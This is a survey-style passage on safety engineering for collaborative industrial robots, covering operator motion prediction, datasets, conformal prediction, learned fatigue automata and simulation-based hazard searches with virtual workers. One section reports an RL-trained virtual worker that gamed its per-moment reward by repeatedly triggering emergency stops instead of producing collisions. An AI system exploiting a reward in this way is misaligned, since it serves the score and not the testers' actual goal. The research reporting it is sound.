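*Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical predictor of operator movement. Three cameras film the operator 25 times a second, and software reduces each set of images to a skeleton of 15 joints with three coordinates each. The predictor takes the last ten skeletons (0.4 s) and outputs the next 25 (one second). Each layer of its neural network combines information from connected joints and from different moments, so the movement of a shoulder can affect the prediction for the wrist.

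Developers train the network on recordings in which they know what happened next. The usual measure of error is the average distance between the predicted and actual joint positions at a given moment $t$:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \|\hat{x}_{v,t} - x_{v,t}\|$$

Here $V$ is the number of joints, $x_{v,t}$ is the true position of joint $v$, and $\hat{x}_{v,t}$ is the predicted one.

This network predicts a single future, which can be misleading when the operator has a choice. Suppose the operator is equally likely to reach for the red box or the blue box, 60 cm apart. A prediction halfway between them is always 30 cm off. A prediction of the red box is right half the time and 60 cm off the other half, so its average error is also 30 cm. Training on the average error therefore does not favor places where the hand might actually go.

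Other predictors therefore output a distribution over future movements:

$$p(\text{future positions} \mid \text{past positions})$$

A simple prediction gives each joint an expected position and a spread around it. If the operator is equally likely to reach for either of two boxes, a better prediction would list both reaches with a probability of 50% each. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) combines the movement with a label for the action, so the robot can recognise the person's intention before the movement ends.

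### Predictions that depend on the robot's plan

None of these distributions takes account of what the robot is about to do. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, add the robot's plan to the condition:

$$p(\text{person's future} \mid \text{past}, \text{robot's plan})$$

Researchers in automated driving had already trained networks to make this prediction, including one network trained on 18 years of continuous driving. Factories have no comparable data, and every new task would need its own. Pandya and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two steps. The robot first estimates which goal the person would choose if left alone. It then estimates how likely the person is to change goals, given the goal the robot is heading for.

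For the sorting cell, suppose the operator's movement so far suggests an 80% chance of reaching for the red box and a 20% chance of reaching for the blue one. The arm plans to go to the red box. If an operator who wanted the red box would stick with it 40% of the time, and one who wanted the blue box would switch to red 5% of the time, the probability of a reach for the red box is

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.33$$

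The same movement gives a prediction of 80% without the arm's plan and 33% with it.

Pandya and colleagues set the probabilities of switching with a handwritten rule instead of learning them from data. Under this rule, people prefer goals that are close to them, far from the robot's goal and close to their original goal. The rule greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but it makes part of the operator model an engineer's assumption once again.

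For comparison, they trained a neural network on simulated people. Its data set had 3.5 million points, or about 97 hours of interaction, which they call impractical to collect with real people. The network and the handwritten rule performed almost equally in simulation. The simulated person changed goals in 17% of runs with the network and 18% with the rule, compared with 61% with a robot that ignored the person.

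They then tested the handwritten rule on 21 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, who used their hand to move a figure on a screen and collect diamonds alongside a virtual robot. The naive robot always went for the nearest diamond. The reactive robot estimated which diamond the person wanted and chose another. The proactive robot used the conditional prediction to stay out of the way of people who seemed to have decided and to steer those who hesitated.

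| | Naive | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the team (mean) | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Hesitation before reaching (mean, seconds) | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| "I often changed" my first choice because of the robot (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The teams collected the most with the naive robot, which Pandya and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that people could easily predict its actions and worked around it. Even so, more participants preferred the proactive robot.

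The third row matters most for an integrator with a data set. The same people reported changing their choice often beside the naive robot and seldom beside the reactive one. Recordings with the reactive robot would show people mostly keeping to their goals, so a predictor trained on them would be wrong about the same people beside the naive robot.

Pandya and colleagues also report a safety probability of 99.96%, but this is a rate per tenth of a second, which makes the system look safer than it is, much as accuracy per frame overstates a detector's performance. In 63 minutes of play on a screen, where collisions did no harm, participants collided with the robot 13 times, or about once every five minutes.

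### What the recordings contain

The best-known recordings of people beside industrial arms are far shorter than 97 hours. One is CHICO, a data set by Sampieri and colleagues. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier data sets, including CHICO and an assembly data set called InHARD, and presents a new one recorded with a laser scanner and motion trackers.

| Data set | People | Length | Tasks | Collisions |
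|---|---|---|---|---|
| InHARD | 16 | 4,800 clips, on average under 8 seconds | Assembly beside a mostly motionless robot | None |
| CHICO | 20 | 240 recordings of about a minute | Seven, including moving parts, polishing, lifting and hammering | 226, with the arm limited to 0.2 m/s |
| LiHRA | An actor | About 7 minutes | Handover, polishing, standing nearby | Three, all staged |

Plahl and colleagues found that only two of the eight earlier data sets, CHICO and HARPER, contain both intended contact, such as a handover, and accidental collisions. Another recorded bumps that were too few and too slight to be useful. Their comparison has a column for collisions but none for near misses, which are presumably much more common in a factory and could show how accidents begin.

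CHICO's collisions are informative because nobody staged them. The participants had little space and a time limit, so they sometimes ran into the arm. They had to turn their backs to the robot while carrying heavy tiles with both hands. Polishing caused the most collisions, because people leaned over the surface and could no longer see the arm. But the arm moved at a fifth of its speed in the 1.15 m example. The recordings therefore cannot show how people react to an arm at full speed, and it would be irresponsible to collect that data.

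Sampieri and colleagues also left every sequence with a collision out of the part of CHICO that predictors learn from, because they wanted the network to learn "correct" collaborative behaviour. This is reasonable for a robot that should be a good partner, but it removes the movements that matter most for a safety function. In one collision they illustrate, the network's predictions follow the operator's arm closely until the impact and then become very irregular.

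LiHRA fills the gap with staged accidents, in which an actor would, for instance, look away while standing within the robot's reach. These scenes can test whether a monitoring program notices a collision, but the actor knew it was coming, and three acted examples cannot be used to estimate how often people get distracted.

The people in these data sets are not typical factory workers. CHICO's participants had an average age of 23 and had just taken a short course on the robot. *The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly* (2024) recorded students and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, all using the same robot arm at one location. They worked at a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that people reach into through built-in gloves, which restricts their movements far more than an open conveyor belt does. *The Magni Human Motion Dataset* (2022) covers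 people who carry out tasks while walking around a mobile robot, with eight minutes of recording per scenario per day.

Newer work relies on the same small collection of datasets. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (October 2026) predicts a person's motion from the past movement of both the person and the robot. It tests this on CHICO, HARPER (17 people), and recordings of five longer kitchen tasks. Such a network can learn how people react to the robots in those recordings, but it has to extrapolate when a robot runs a different program.

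### How accurate are the predictions?

A useful baseline is to predict that the person will not move. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares several predictors with this baseline on Human3.6M, a standard collection of everyday movements such as walking and eating. Sampieri and colleagues made the same comparison over a longer period, on both Human3.6M and CHICO. The prediction errors are averages over all joints.

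| Test | Time ahead | Person stays still | Best predictor compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human3.6M, 2026 comparison | 0.4 s | 88 mm | 57 mm |
| Human3.6M, 2022 comparison | 1.0 s | 153 mm | 112 mm |
| CHICO, 2022 comparison | 1.0 s | 111 mm | 85 mm |

The predictors clearly beat the baseline, but not by a wide margin. On CHICO, a trained network reduces the error by less than a quarter compared with assuming that the operator stays still. Progress on the everyday movements also looks slow. The best predictor in the 2022 comparison had an error of 58 mm at 0.4 s, only one millimetre more than the best in the 2026 comparison, although the 2026 comparison may leave out stronger recent methods. The 2026 paper's own predictor, which is part of a complete safety system, had an error of 69 mm. Its developers think the error is higher because it predicts only 13 joints, while the others usually predict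 22.

The error at the hand, the part of the body most likely to touch the robot arm, also can't be seen in an average over all the joints. In CHICO, the average error for the right hand was 70 mm at 0.4 s and 126 mm at one second. The 1.15 m example allows only 50 mm for uncertainty in the person's position. An integrator who replaced the worst-case walking speed with these predictions would need a much larger allowance, based on the large errors rather than the average.

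Sampieri and colleagues also tested whether their network could predict collisions. They compared the predicted movement of two people with the known path of the arm and counted a collision whenever a person and the arm came within 13 cm. The network's warnings were correct 84% of the time, but it detected only 54% of the collisions. This is not surprising, since its average error for the right hand one second ahead is almost as large as the 13 cm threshold.

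The CHICO figures for movement measure performance on four people whose recordings were not used in training. The usual split of Human3.6M tests on a single person. Other studies train and test on the same people. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) recorded five people as they picked up workpieces and put a random 80% of each person's data into the training set, so its test results cannot show how well the model would work for anyone else.

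Sampieri and colleagues split CHICO and Human3.6M so that every task performed by a test person was also performed by other people in the training data. The results therefore do not show how well the network would predict an operator who starts a new task. Differences between the known tasks suggest that this could matter. On CHICO, the one-second error was 49 mm for hammering and 116 mm for lifting parts onto a high shelf.

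All these tests start from fairly clean positions. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* added noise to the positions and found that the predicted movements followed the real ones less closely and the results varied more. The paper concludes that a predictor should report greater uncertainty when its sensors get worse, so that the robot can keep a larger distance.

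### Conformal prediction

An integrator who wants to use such a predictor needs a radius around the predicted hand position that will usually contain the real hand. Conformal prediction is a method for finding one. It treats the predictor as a closed box and needs only a set of cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases. With 99 of them and a target of at most 5% misses, it works like this:

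1. Run the predictor on each of the 99 cases and measure the distance between the predicted and the actual hand position.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th smallest as the radius. If it is 18 cm, for example, the robot treats every point within 18 cm of a new prediction as a place where the hand may be.

The reasoning behind this is short. Add the error of the next, unknown case to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For $n$ cases and an error target $\alpha$, the rank to choose is

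$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The result holds for any predictor, though a poor one gets a large radius. The method doesn't assume that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution, which makes it attractive for human movement.

The argument needs exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. This assumption fails when the operator adapts. Suppose the first 99 cases come from the operator's first day, when the operator moved cautiously. A month later the operator reaches faster, and the errors tend to be larger. The new case is then more likely to have a rank of 96 or above, and the miss rate may rise to 10% or 30% even though the software has not changed.

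The robot can cause the shift itself. Once it uses the 18 cm radius, it moves closer to the operator than it did during calibration. The operator may respond by moving differently, in which case the calibration cases no longer represent the operator's behavior.

Even when the assumption holds, 5% is a lot. At ten predictions a second, the robot makes 36,000 predictions an hour, and the expected number of misses is

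$$0.05 \times 36{,}000 = 1{,}800$$

Most misses would be harmless, because the robot arm is elsewhere or the operator's hand is only just outside the circle. But the method does not limit how far outside the hand can be or how the misses cluster, so they could all fall in the three minutes when the operator is clearing a jam.

The integrator can improve on this by counting whole approaches instead of single predictions. The integrator records 99 approaches, takes the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these errors as the radius. Then at most 5% of new approaches contain a miss. With 20 approaches an hour, that means at most one approach with a miss per hour on average, instead of 1,800 bad predictions, but the radius is larger. Stricter targets soon become impractical because $n$ calibration approaches cannot guarantee an error rate below $1/(n+1)$. The integrator would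 need about 33 million calibration approaches to meet the person detector's limit of one in 33 million.

A guarantee for new operators has to count each person as one case, because thousands of cases from one operator are not exchangeable with a case from a stranger. CHICO has six people outside the training set. Even if all six were available for calibration, the best guarantee would be a 6/7 (86%) probability that a new person's largest error stays within the largest error of those six. That also assumes the new person is exchangeable with a group of 23-year-olds in a laboratory.

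### Guarantees when behaviour shifts

Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to data that change, but each extension either assumes something about the change or guarantees less.

If only the mix of situations changes, for example because of a new production schedule, the integrator can weight the calibration cases. Suppose operators carried heavy parts in 20% of the calibration cases and now do so in 60% of their work. When looking for the radius, the integrator then counts each heavy case 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each of the others 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. This restores the 5% target if the weights are right and operators still carry out each task as they did before.

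The integrator can also allow for a limited amount of change in the operator's behaviour. If the new behaviour differs from the old in at most a share $\delta$ of cases, the miss rate cannot rise above $\alpha + \delta$. For $\delta$ = 3%, the integrator can stay within 5% by aiming for a 2% miss rate and using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. However, someone has to supply $\delta$ before the operator has changed, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

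Adaptive conformal inference avoids such assumptions by correcting the radius during operation. Let $m_t$ be 1 if prediction $t$ missed and 0 if it did not. After each prediction, the controller updates its working target:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.05 - m_t)$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, for example, each miss lowers the target by 0.0095, which enlarges the radius, and each success raises the target by 0.0005, which lets the radius shrink. If the target falls too low for the calibration cases to support, the region becomes unlimited and the arm has to stop.

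Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives

$$\text{misses} = 0.05\,T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}$$

The working target can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because an unlimited region never misses and an empty one always does. With $\alpha_1$ = 0.05, an hour of 36,000 predictions must therefore contain between 1,704 and 1,806 misses. This holds however the operator behaves, even if they try to fool the robot.

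It is a poor basis for a protective stop, though, because it guarantees only the average over the hour, not the next prediction. With a starting target of 5% and 99 calibration cases, the region becomes unlimited only after five misses in a row. That takes half a second, in which a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels a metre. The calculation also assumes that the controller detects each miss immediately. If it predicts one second ahead, it detects a miss a second later, after making ten more predictions.

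These methods suit decisions in which a mistake wastes time, such as which block the arm should pick next to stay out of the operator's way. The protective stop can then rely on an upper bound on how fast people move, which does not depend on the operator's habits.

### Learning an automaton from recordings

A motion predictor forecasts about a second ahead, which is too short for questions about a whole task, such as whether the operator will still be able to finish it when tired. Engineers can answer such questions with a model checker if they have an automaton that models the operator, and programs can learn parts of it from recordings.

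Lestingi and her colleagues in Milan developed an algorithm for this called L\*SHA. It produces a stochastic hybrid automaton. Like the hand-built automaton for the sorting cell, it has states such as standing and walking, but each state also has an equation that describes how a physical quantity, here the person's fatigue, changes over time. The rates in the equation are random because people tire and recover at different speeds.

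The algorithm alternates between proposing an automaton and checking it against the recorded traces, which are sequences of actions with the fatigue measured during each. For each sequence, it finds which of several known curves best fits the fatigue, then tests statistically whether the curve's rates match those of an existing state. For example, people recover along the same kind of curve whether sitting or standing, but they recover faster when sitting, so the algorithm adds a separate state for sitting. It stops when no trace contradicts the automaton.

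Lestingi and colleagues started with a hand-built model in which people could only stand or walk. They then collected 5,407 traces of about 340 seconds each from simulated people in a hospital who also ran, sat and carried loads. They estimated that collecting the same amount of data from real people would take 21 workdays of non-stop operation. The traces total 511 hours, so this estimate assumes 24-hour days, and the work would fill 64 eight-hour shifts. The learning algorithm took about 37 minutes and returned an automaton with five times as many states as the hand-built model.

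The team then used both models to estimate how likely a robot was to complete its mission in a given time, and compared the estimates with results from simulated or partly simulated runs. In one scenario with a ten-minute limit, the hand-built model gave a 95% chance of success and the learned model gave 79%, while the observed rate was 74%. Across the five scenarios not used for training, the learned model's relative error was about 17 percentage points lower on average. Its fatigue estimates were better for 11 of 14 people, and the other three were staff who hardly tired.

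This supports the claim that a learned model can correct an optimistic hand-built one. The evidence for real people is weaker because scripted figures produced all the training traces, so the algorithm recovered behaviour that the researchers had largely programmed themselves. A real user did choose the simulated people's actions in the test runs, and the fatigue curves came from physical trials. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) has a similar limitation. It learns an automaton of a car driver to check whether a safe controller exists for that driver, but the driver is a simulation built with ACT-R, the cognitive model that is laborious to translate for verification tools. Learning makes the translation easier but does not show that real drivers behave like the simulation.

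A designer can use the learned automaton to estimate the highest level of fatigue each person is likely to reach, and to estimate the probability of success to within five percentage points. If the estimates show that a patient would become exhausted on the way to the examination room, the designer can change the order of the tasks. Like Lestingi's method for analysing human errors, the tool relies on random simulations instead of proof and does not cover industrial arms.

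The learned states also depend on what the researchers chose to measure. The algorithm separates two actions only if they affect fatigue differently, so speaking and eating do not appear in the model. If an operator beside a robot arm knelt to tie a shoe and recovered as quickly as when standing, the algorithm would not give kneeling its own state. The algorithm also does not yet learn how often people choose each action, although the team plans to add this. An integrator could learn from the model that operators sometimes run, but not whether they run once an hour or once a year.

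## How are dangerous situations found that the data do not contain?

Engineers can use simulation to find dangerous situations missing from their recordings, since they cannot provoke real accidents to fill the gaps. Falsification is an automated search for a simulated situation that violates a stated requirement. A program simulates the robot cell repeatedly, using the results of earlier runs to choose new conditions that bring it closer to a violation.

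### How falsification works

The sorting cell's distance rule requires a stop whenever $d \le S_p$. To search for a violation, a falsification tool repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for the conditions that can vary, such as the brightness of the lamp and the speed of the belt.
2. Simulate the cell under these conditions, including the camera image, the learned detector and the arm.
3. Measure how close the run came to violating the requirement.
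4. Pass the result to an optimiser, which chooses the values for the next run.

For the distance rule, the third step can use the smallest margin at any moment when the controller was not commanding a stop:

$$\rho = \min_{t:\ \text{no stop}(t)} \big(d(t) - S_p(t)\big)$$

If $\rho$ is positive, the run obeyed the rule throughout. If it is zero or negative, the tool has found a violation. With invented numbers, a search might go like this:

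| Run | Illuminance (lux) | Belt speed (m/s) | Margin $\rho$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

The first three runs suggest that light hardly matters and belt speed matters a lot, so the optimiser tries a faster belt and finds a violation.

This test needs no labeled images, because the simulator placed the operator's hand and can supply $d$ exactly, and the rule doesn't specify what the detector should output. If the detector misses the hand but the arm still stops, the run passes.

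Using the margin to guide the search is valuable when violations are rare. If a violation occurs only when three conditions are each in the worst tenth of their range, one random run in 1,000 finds it, and 200 random runs have an 82% chance of finding nothing. But guidance works only if similar conditions produce similar margins. If the detector fails to detect a gloved hand only at one particular angle, runs at nearby angles look perfectly safe, and the optimiser does little better than chance.

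### A risk model for the sorting cell

Someone has to decide what the search may vary and what counts as a violation. Camilli and colleagues derive both from a risk model, which they write in an extended version of an existing modelling language called RiskML. For the sorting cell, part of the model looks like this:

- Situation: the operator and the robot interact closely. An indicator for this is that both are in the shared space.
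- Event: the distance between them is insufficient.
- Event condition: the distance is below a threshold, which changes with the robot's motion and comes from the distance rule in ISO/TS 15066.
- Goal at risk: no contact happens.
- Domain features: the light in the working area, the speed of the person (0 to 2.0 m/s) and the speed of the robot (0.5 to 2.0 m/s).

A domain feature is a measurable property of the workplace that affects a learned component. Camilli and colleagues added this concept to RiskML so that a search could vary lamps and speeds, which produces scenes an engineer can recognise, instead of single pixels, which mostly produces images no camera would record.

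Adigun and colleagues built a prototype of the process in CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator. The prototype uses metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods that learn from earlier runs and need no formula for the result. The neural network runs inside the simulated cell because studies they cite found that testing a network separately from its system uncovers fewer safety violations.

In one example, raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s caused a violation. The objects and the arm moved faster, so the arm needed a larger safety zone. The arm was also no longer synchronized with the belt, and the last object dropped off the end. The operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera.

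This hazard would be hard to find in a set of labelled images because it arises from a combination of belt speed, timing and camera position. The speed also changes the requirement. In the 1.15 m example, a hand 0.9 m away is far enough from an arm moving at 0.5 m/s but too close to one moving at 1.0 m/s. The case illustrates the method more than it tests it, though, because Adigun and colleagues had not yet compared their search with random sampling.

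After the search, they label each run as compliant or non-compliant and fit a decision tree to produce readable rules. In their example, an illuminance below 100 lux makes a violation very likely. An integrator could install a better lamp or retrain the detector on images from the conditions that a rule describes. The rules found depend heavily on the chosen search range. A search limited to the paper's own example range, which starts at 100 lux, would never have tried a darker room.

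Adigun and colleagues also want to use the tree to estimate how likely each event is. Integrators should treat these estimates with caution because the search deliberately concentrates on bad conditions. The share of runs that end in a violation therefore does not measure how often violations would happen in a factory.

In *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023) grouped the failures from a collaborative robot case by similarity and ranked several search algorithms by how varied the failures they found were. They concluded that risk metrics make the search effective, but that choosing an algorithm by its number of failures alone may mislead. An integrator learns less from many collisions in the same situation than from fewer collisions with different causes.

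### Simulated workers who provoke collisions

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology searched for dangerous situations by varying the worker's behaviour instead of the workplace's conditions. They simulated a robot that moves parts between the two sides of a table, protected by fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. The requirement was that a person could touch the robot only when it stood still.

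Every 0.2 seconds, a virtual worker performs one of 30 movements, which combine five ways of walking or turning with six postures of the upper body. An attempt consists of eight movements, so there are $30^8$, or about 656 billion, possible attempts. The program chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and returns more often to branches that have earned high rewards, while still trying new ones. The reward after each movement is

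$$\frac{e^{v}}{d^2 + 1}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the robot's fastest joint in m/s and $d$ is the worker's distance from the robot in metres. Next to a robot moving at 1 m/s, a worker earns 1.4 at a distance of one metre and 2.7 at ten centimetres. There is also a penalty if the attempt ends without a collision.

The researchers planted one flaw in each of three versions of the cell: a scanner field that was too narrow, a robot elbow that stuck out into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence. They ran each search ten times per version, with up to 200 attempts per run. The search that used random movements found the hazard in 14 of its 30 runs, and two variants of tree search found it in 28 and 29. With the narrow scanner field, the random search needed 167 attempts on average, and the tree searches needed 70 and 50.

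The researchers started the worker at the end of the cell where the flaw was. They argue that any user would choose a meaningful starting point, but a user doesn't know where the flaws are and would have to repeat the search from several places.

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) gives the worker a jointed arm that can reach around barriers. It also estimates the force of each collision, so that only contact above the limit for the affected body region counts as unsafe. People who had not worked on the method designed six workplaces with one flaw each, which reduces the risk that the researchers made the test too easy. Each search had ten runs of up to 320 attempts. The table gives the average number of attempts needed and, in brackets, how many of the ten runs missed the hazard.

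| Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16 (0) | 37 (0) |
| Sensor mat too narrow, so a worker can walk around it | 132 (1) | 203 (4) |
| Reduced speed safe for arms but not for the head | 83 (0) | 116 (1) |
| Robot reachable through a light curtain before it stops | 15 (0) | 29 (0) |
| Worker in one robot's scanner zone can reach the other robot | 69 (0) | 174 (2) |
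| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 (0) | 71 (0) |

The runs vary so much that most of these differences could individually be due to chance. But the tree search was faster at all six workplaces, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good. The random search still found the hazard in 53 of 60 runs, so most of the planted flaws were not very hard to find.

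The tree search missed a dangerous collision only once. In that case, it found a way for the worker to walk around the sensor mat and touch the robot, but with less force than the limit. That contact earned a fairly high reward, so the search kept returning to it and never found the more violent collision nearby.

### Small deviations from the normal workflow

Simulating a worker who lunges at a robot in 0.2-second steps leaves out the worker's job. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, therefore searched over whole work steps. Their simulated worker fetches parts for a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished parts away. The normal sequence is to walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait.

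Four kinds of action in six positions give 4,096 sequences. Most are impossible, since a worker can't put down a part without having picked one up, and a small automaton of the workflow reduces them to 266. The program sorts these by how many basic errors separate them from the normal sequence, where an error adds, omits or replaces a step or swaps two neighbours. It simulates the sequences with the fewest errors first, at normal walking speed. It then takes the riskiest ones and varies the walking speed and the place where the worker puts the part, to make them riskier still. The score for risk is

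$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is slower than a critical speed} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is at least that fast and not touching the worker} \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if it is at least that fast and touching the worker} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the estimated collision force and $F_{\max}$ the limit for that part of the body. The researchers treated anything above 1.7 as unsafe, which means contact at more than 70% of the limit.

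With 500 simulated runs, this search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, while random sampling from the same 266 sequences found 26.7. With 300 runs the advantage disappeared (16.9 against 17.2), though the hazardous sequences the search found were closer to the normal workflow, with 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. The advantage probably disappeared because the first pass received only 60% of the runs, so with 300 runs it covered 180 of the 266 sequences. A variant that picked risky sequences at random instead of in strict order did worse than random sampling with both budgets, because it wasted runs on harmless sequences.

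These figures count sequences rather than separate design faults. The researchers built in flaws that let the arm and the vehicle each hit the worker, and many of the 34 sequences may lead to the same collision. The errors are also more frequent than "small deviations" suggests. Three errors in six steps is a far higher rate than in Askarpour and colleagues' model, where the worker makes at most four in about twenty.

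### When the reward is wrong

The risk score determines what the search looks for, so a badly chosen score can lead it away from accidents. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the control code of a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. They trained a virtual worker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

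At first the worker earned a reward at every moment, based on the risk at that moment. It learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step back so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out, because many mildly risky moments earned more in total than one collision. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each attempt, which also cut computing time by 19% to 61%.

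With the better reward, the learned search found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it did not find many more types of collision. The researchers classified the collisions, for instance by direction and speed, and counted the types each method found in nine test settings. Out of a possible total of 78, the learned search found 62 and random movement found 59. This supports the warning against judging a search by the number of failures it finds, although it is a single case.

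Some of the collisions were still informative. In one, the worker had learned to approach through a gap between the robot's laser scanner fields, a gap that an engineer can close.

*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) combines distance, robot speed and the direction of the person's head into one hazard score. In its comparison of a dangerous and a harmless handover, distance, not speed, accounted for the difference. A search using a score based mainly on speed would have ranked the dangerous handover little higher than the harmless one.

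### What someone has to write down first

All these methods need a violation that a program can measure. None needs a definition of correct behaviour for a single component.

| Method | What counts as a violation | What the search can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model with domain features | Distance below the threshold from the standard | Listed features, each within a stated range |
| Virtual worker, 2020 | Contact with a moving robot | 30 movements |
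| Virtual worker, 2021 | Contact above the force limit | 36 movements, plus every arm position within the joints' limits |
| Work sequences, 2021 | Contact above 70% of the force limit | 266 sequences, walking speed and where the part goes |

A search can treat the simulated cell as a black box, even if the cell contains a neural network, so it does not need the logical description of the cell that a model checker requires. Many integrators already have a simulation from planning the layout.

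However, these searches do not fully make up for the missing specification. Like proofs based on a simulator, they cover only what the simulator can produce. If its model of a hand has no glove, no search will show how the detector handles gloves. The searches are also limited to the movements in the last column of the table. None of the virtual workers can kneel, so none of the searches would have revealed that the Fraunhofer person detector missed a kneeling worker.

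The evidence for learned components is more limited than it appears. Of the searches described here, only those by Adigun and colleagues set out to test systems with such components. The three studies by Huck, Ledermann and Kröger show that a search can find flaws in a cell's layout and programming, but they use scanners, light curtains and sensor mats, and in the mobile robot study the simulator gives the controller the worker's true position.

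### From the simulator to the factory

A simulated camera image has cleaner light, simpler surfaces and less dirt than a real one. A detector may therefore miss a hand in simulation that it would detect in reality, or detect one in simulation that it would miss in reality. Huck and colleagues describe both kinds of error for simulation in general and worry more about the second, in which a real hazard does not appear in the simulation. Their simulated worker always walks along the expected path, so the search cannot find collisions caused by a detour.

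A fair test would repeat the simulated collisions on real equipment, with a dummy in place of the worker, and count how many occur. None of the studies by Huck and his co-authors does this. Their success rates all measure how well a search finds flaws in a simulation, and the researchers had put most of those flaws there themselves.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In the 2020 study, one variant of the tree search missed the protruding elbow in two runs out of ten. Suppose an integrator thinks there is an even chance that a cell has a flaw of this sort. After one run without a collision, the probability is still

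$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

Three clean runs with different random seeds would bring the chance of missing a flaw below 1%, if each run misses independently. But that applies only to flaws the virtual worker can trigger. If it cannot kneel, every run will miss a collision that requires kneeling.

A thousand runs without a failure under randomly drawn conditions put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for those conditions, by the same calculation as for failure-free hours. A guided search offers no such bound because each run depends on the earlier ones.

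Huck and colleagues accept that their method can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. They argue that formal analysis can also miss hazards, because its models leave out details such as stopping times and the shape of a fence. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) combines the two approaches. A program explores a coarse model of the cell completely and passes every suspicious sequence of events to the detailed simulation. This combination outperformed the guided search overall, though the guided search did better in some cases. It looks like the most promising way to address the uncertainty left by a search that finds no violations, but it is complete only for the events in the coarse model.

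The opposite problem is that the search can find hazards that would never happen. A virtual worker will bend sideways over a scanner field only because doing so earns a reward. The 2021 study of six workplaces also counts contact as dangerous when the robot is moving away from the person, since its simple body model can't determine the direction of impact reliably. Huck and colleagues therefore save every unsafe sequence so that an engineer can replay it and decide whether it is realistic. The extra work seems reasonable, because an engineer can dismiss an absurd collision quickly. However, this step reintroduces human judgement, and the engineer may dismiss as absurd something that a tired operator will later do.

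Other researchers test robots without searching for violations. *SASSI*, by Lesage and Alexander, simulates collaborative robots and judges a set of tests by how many of the relevant situations it covers. This protects against a search that keeps finding the same collision, but again someone has to list the situations. *HRIBench* (2026) tests learned robot programs with people in set roles, including an intruder who disrupts the task. After the disruption, the programs frequently continued their original plan and came unsafely close to the person. An integrator could use that result to choose where to start a search.

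Computing time remains a practical limit. In the mobile robot study, even with the better reward, a test run took between 20 and 53 hours on average, depending on the setting. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reduces the number of tests with a surrogate, a fast model trained in advance to predict test outcomes. The method corrects the surrogate as real results come in and uses it to select the next scenario. A surrogate that wrongly predicts a harmless outcome could still steer the search away from a hazard, so the method also reserves some tests for unfamiliar scenarios.

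Few integrators are likely to work this way yet. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, reports that practice is seen as fragmented and often improvised. *Continuous Integration and Deployment in Manufacturing Process Design* (Hader, Tekin and Schlund, 2026) describes a system that runs safety tests automatically on the shop floor when someone updates a collaborative robot's program. An integrator could add each confirmed collision from a simulator to such tests, so that they would catch it if a later update brought it back.

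## Can a robot be kept safe without correct models?

A learned component may still be unsafe even when a search finds no collision, so engineers can build the cell to keep its wrong answers from causing harm. The learned component proposes what the robot should do, and a much simpler device can override it.

### Overruling the learned component

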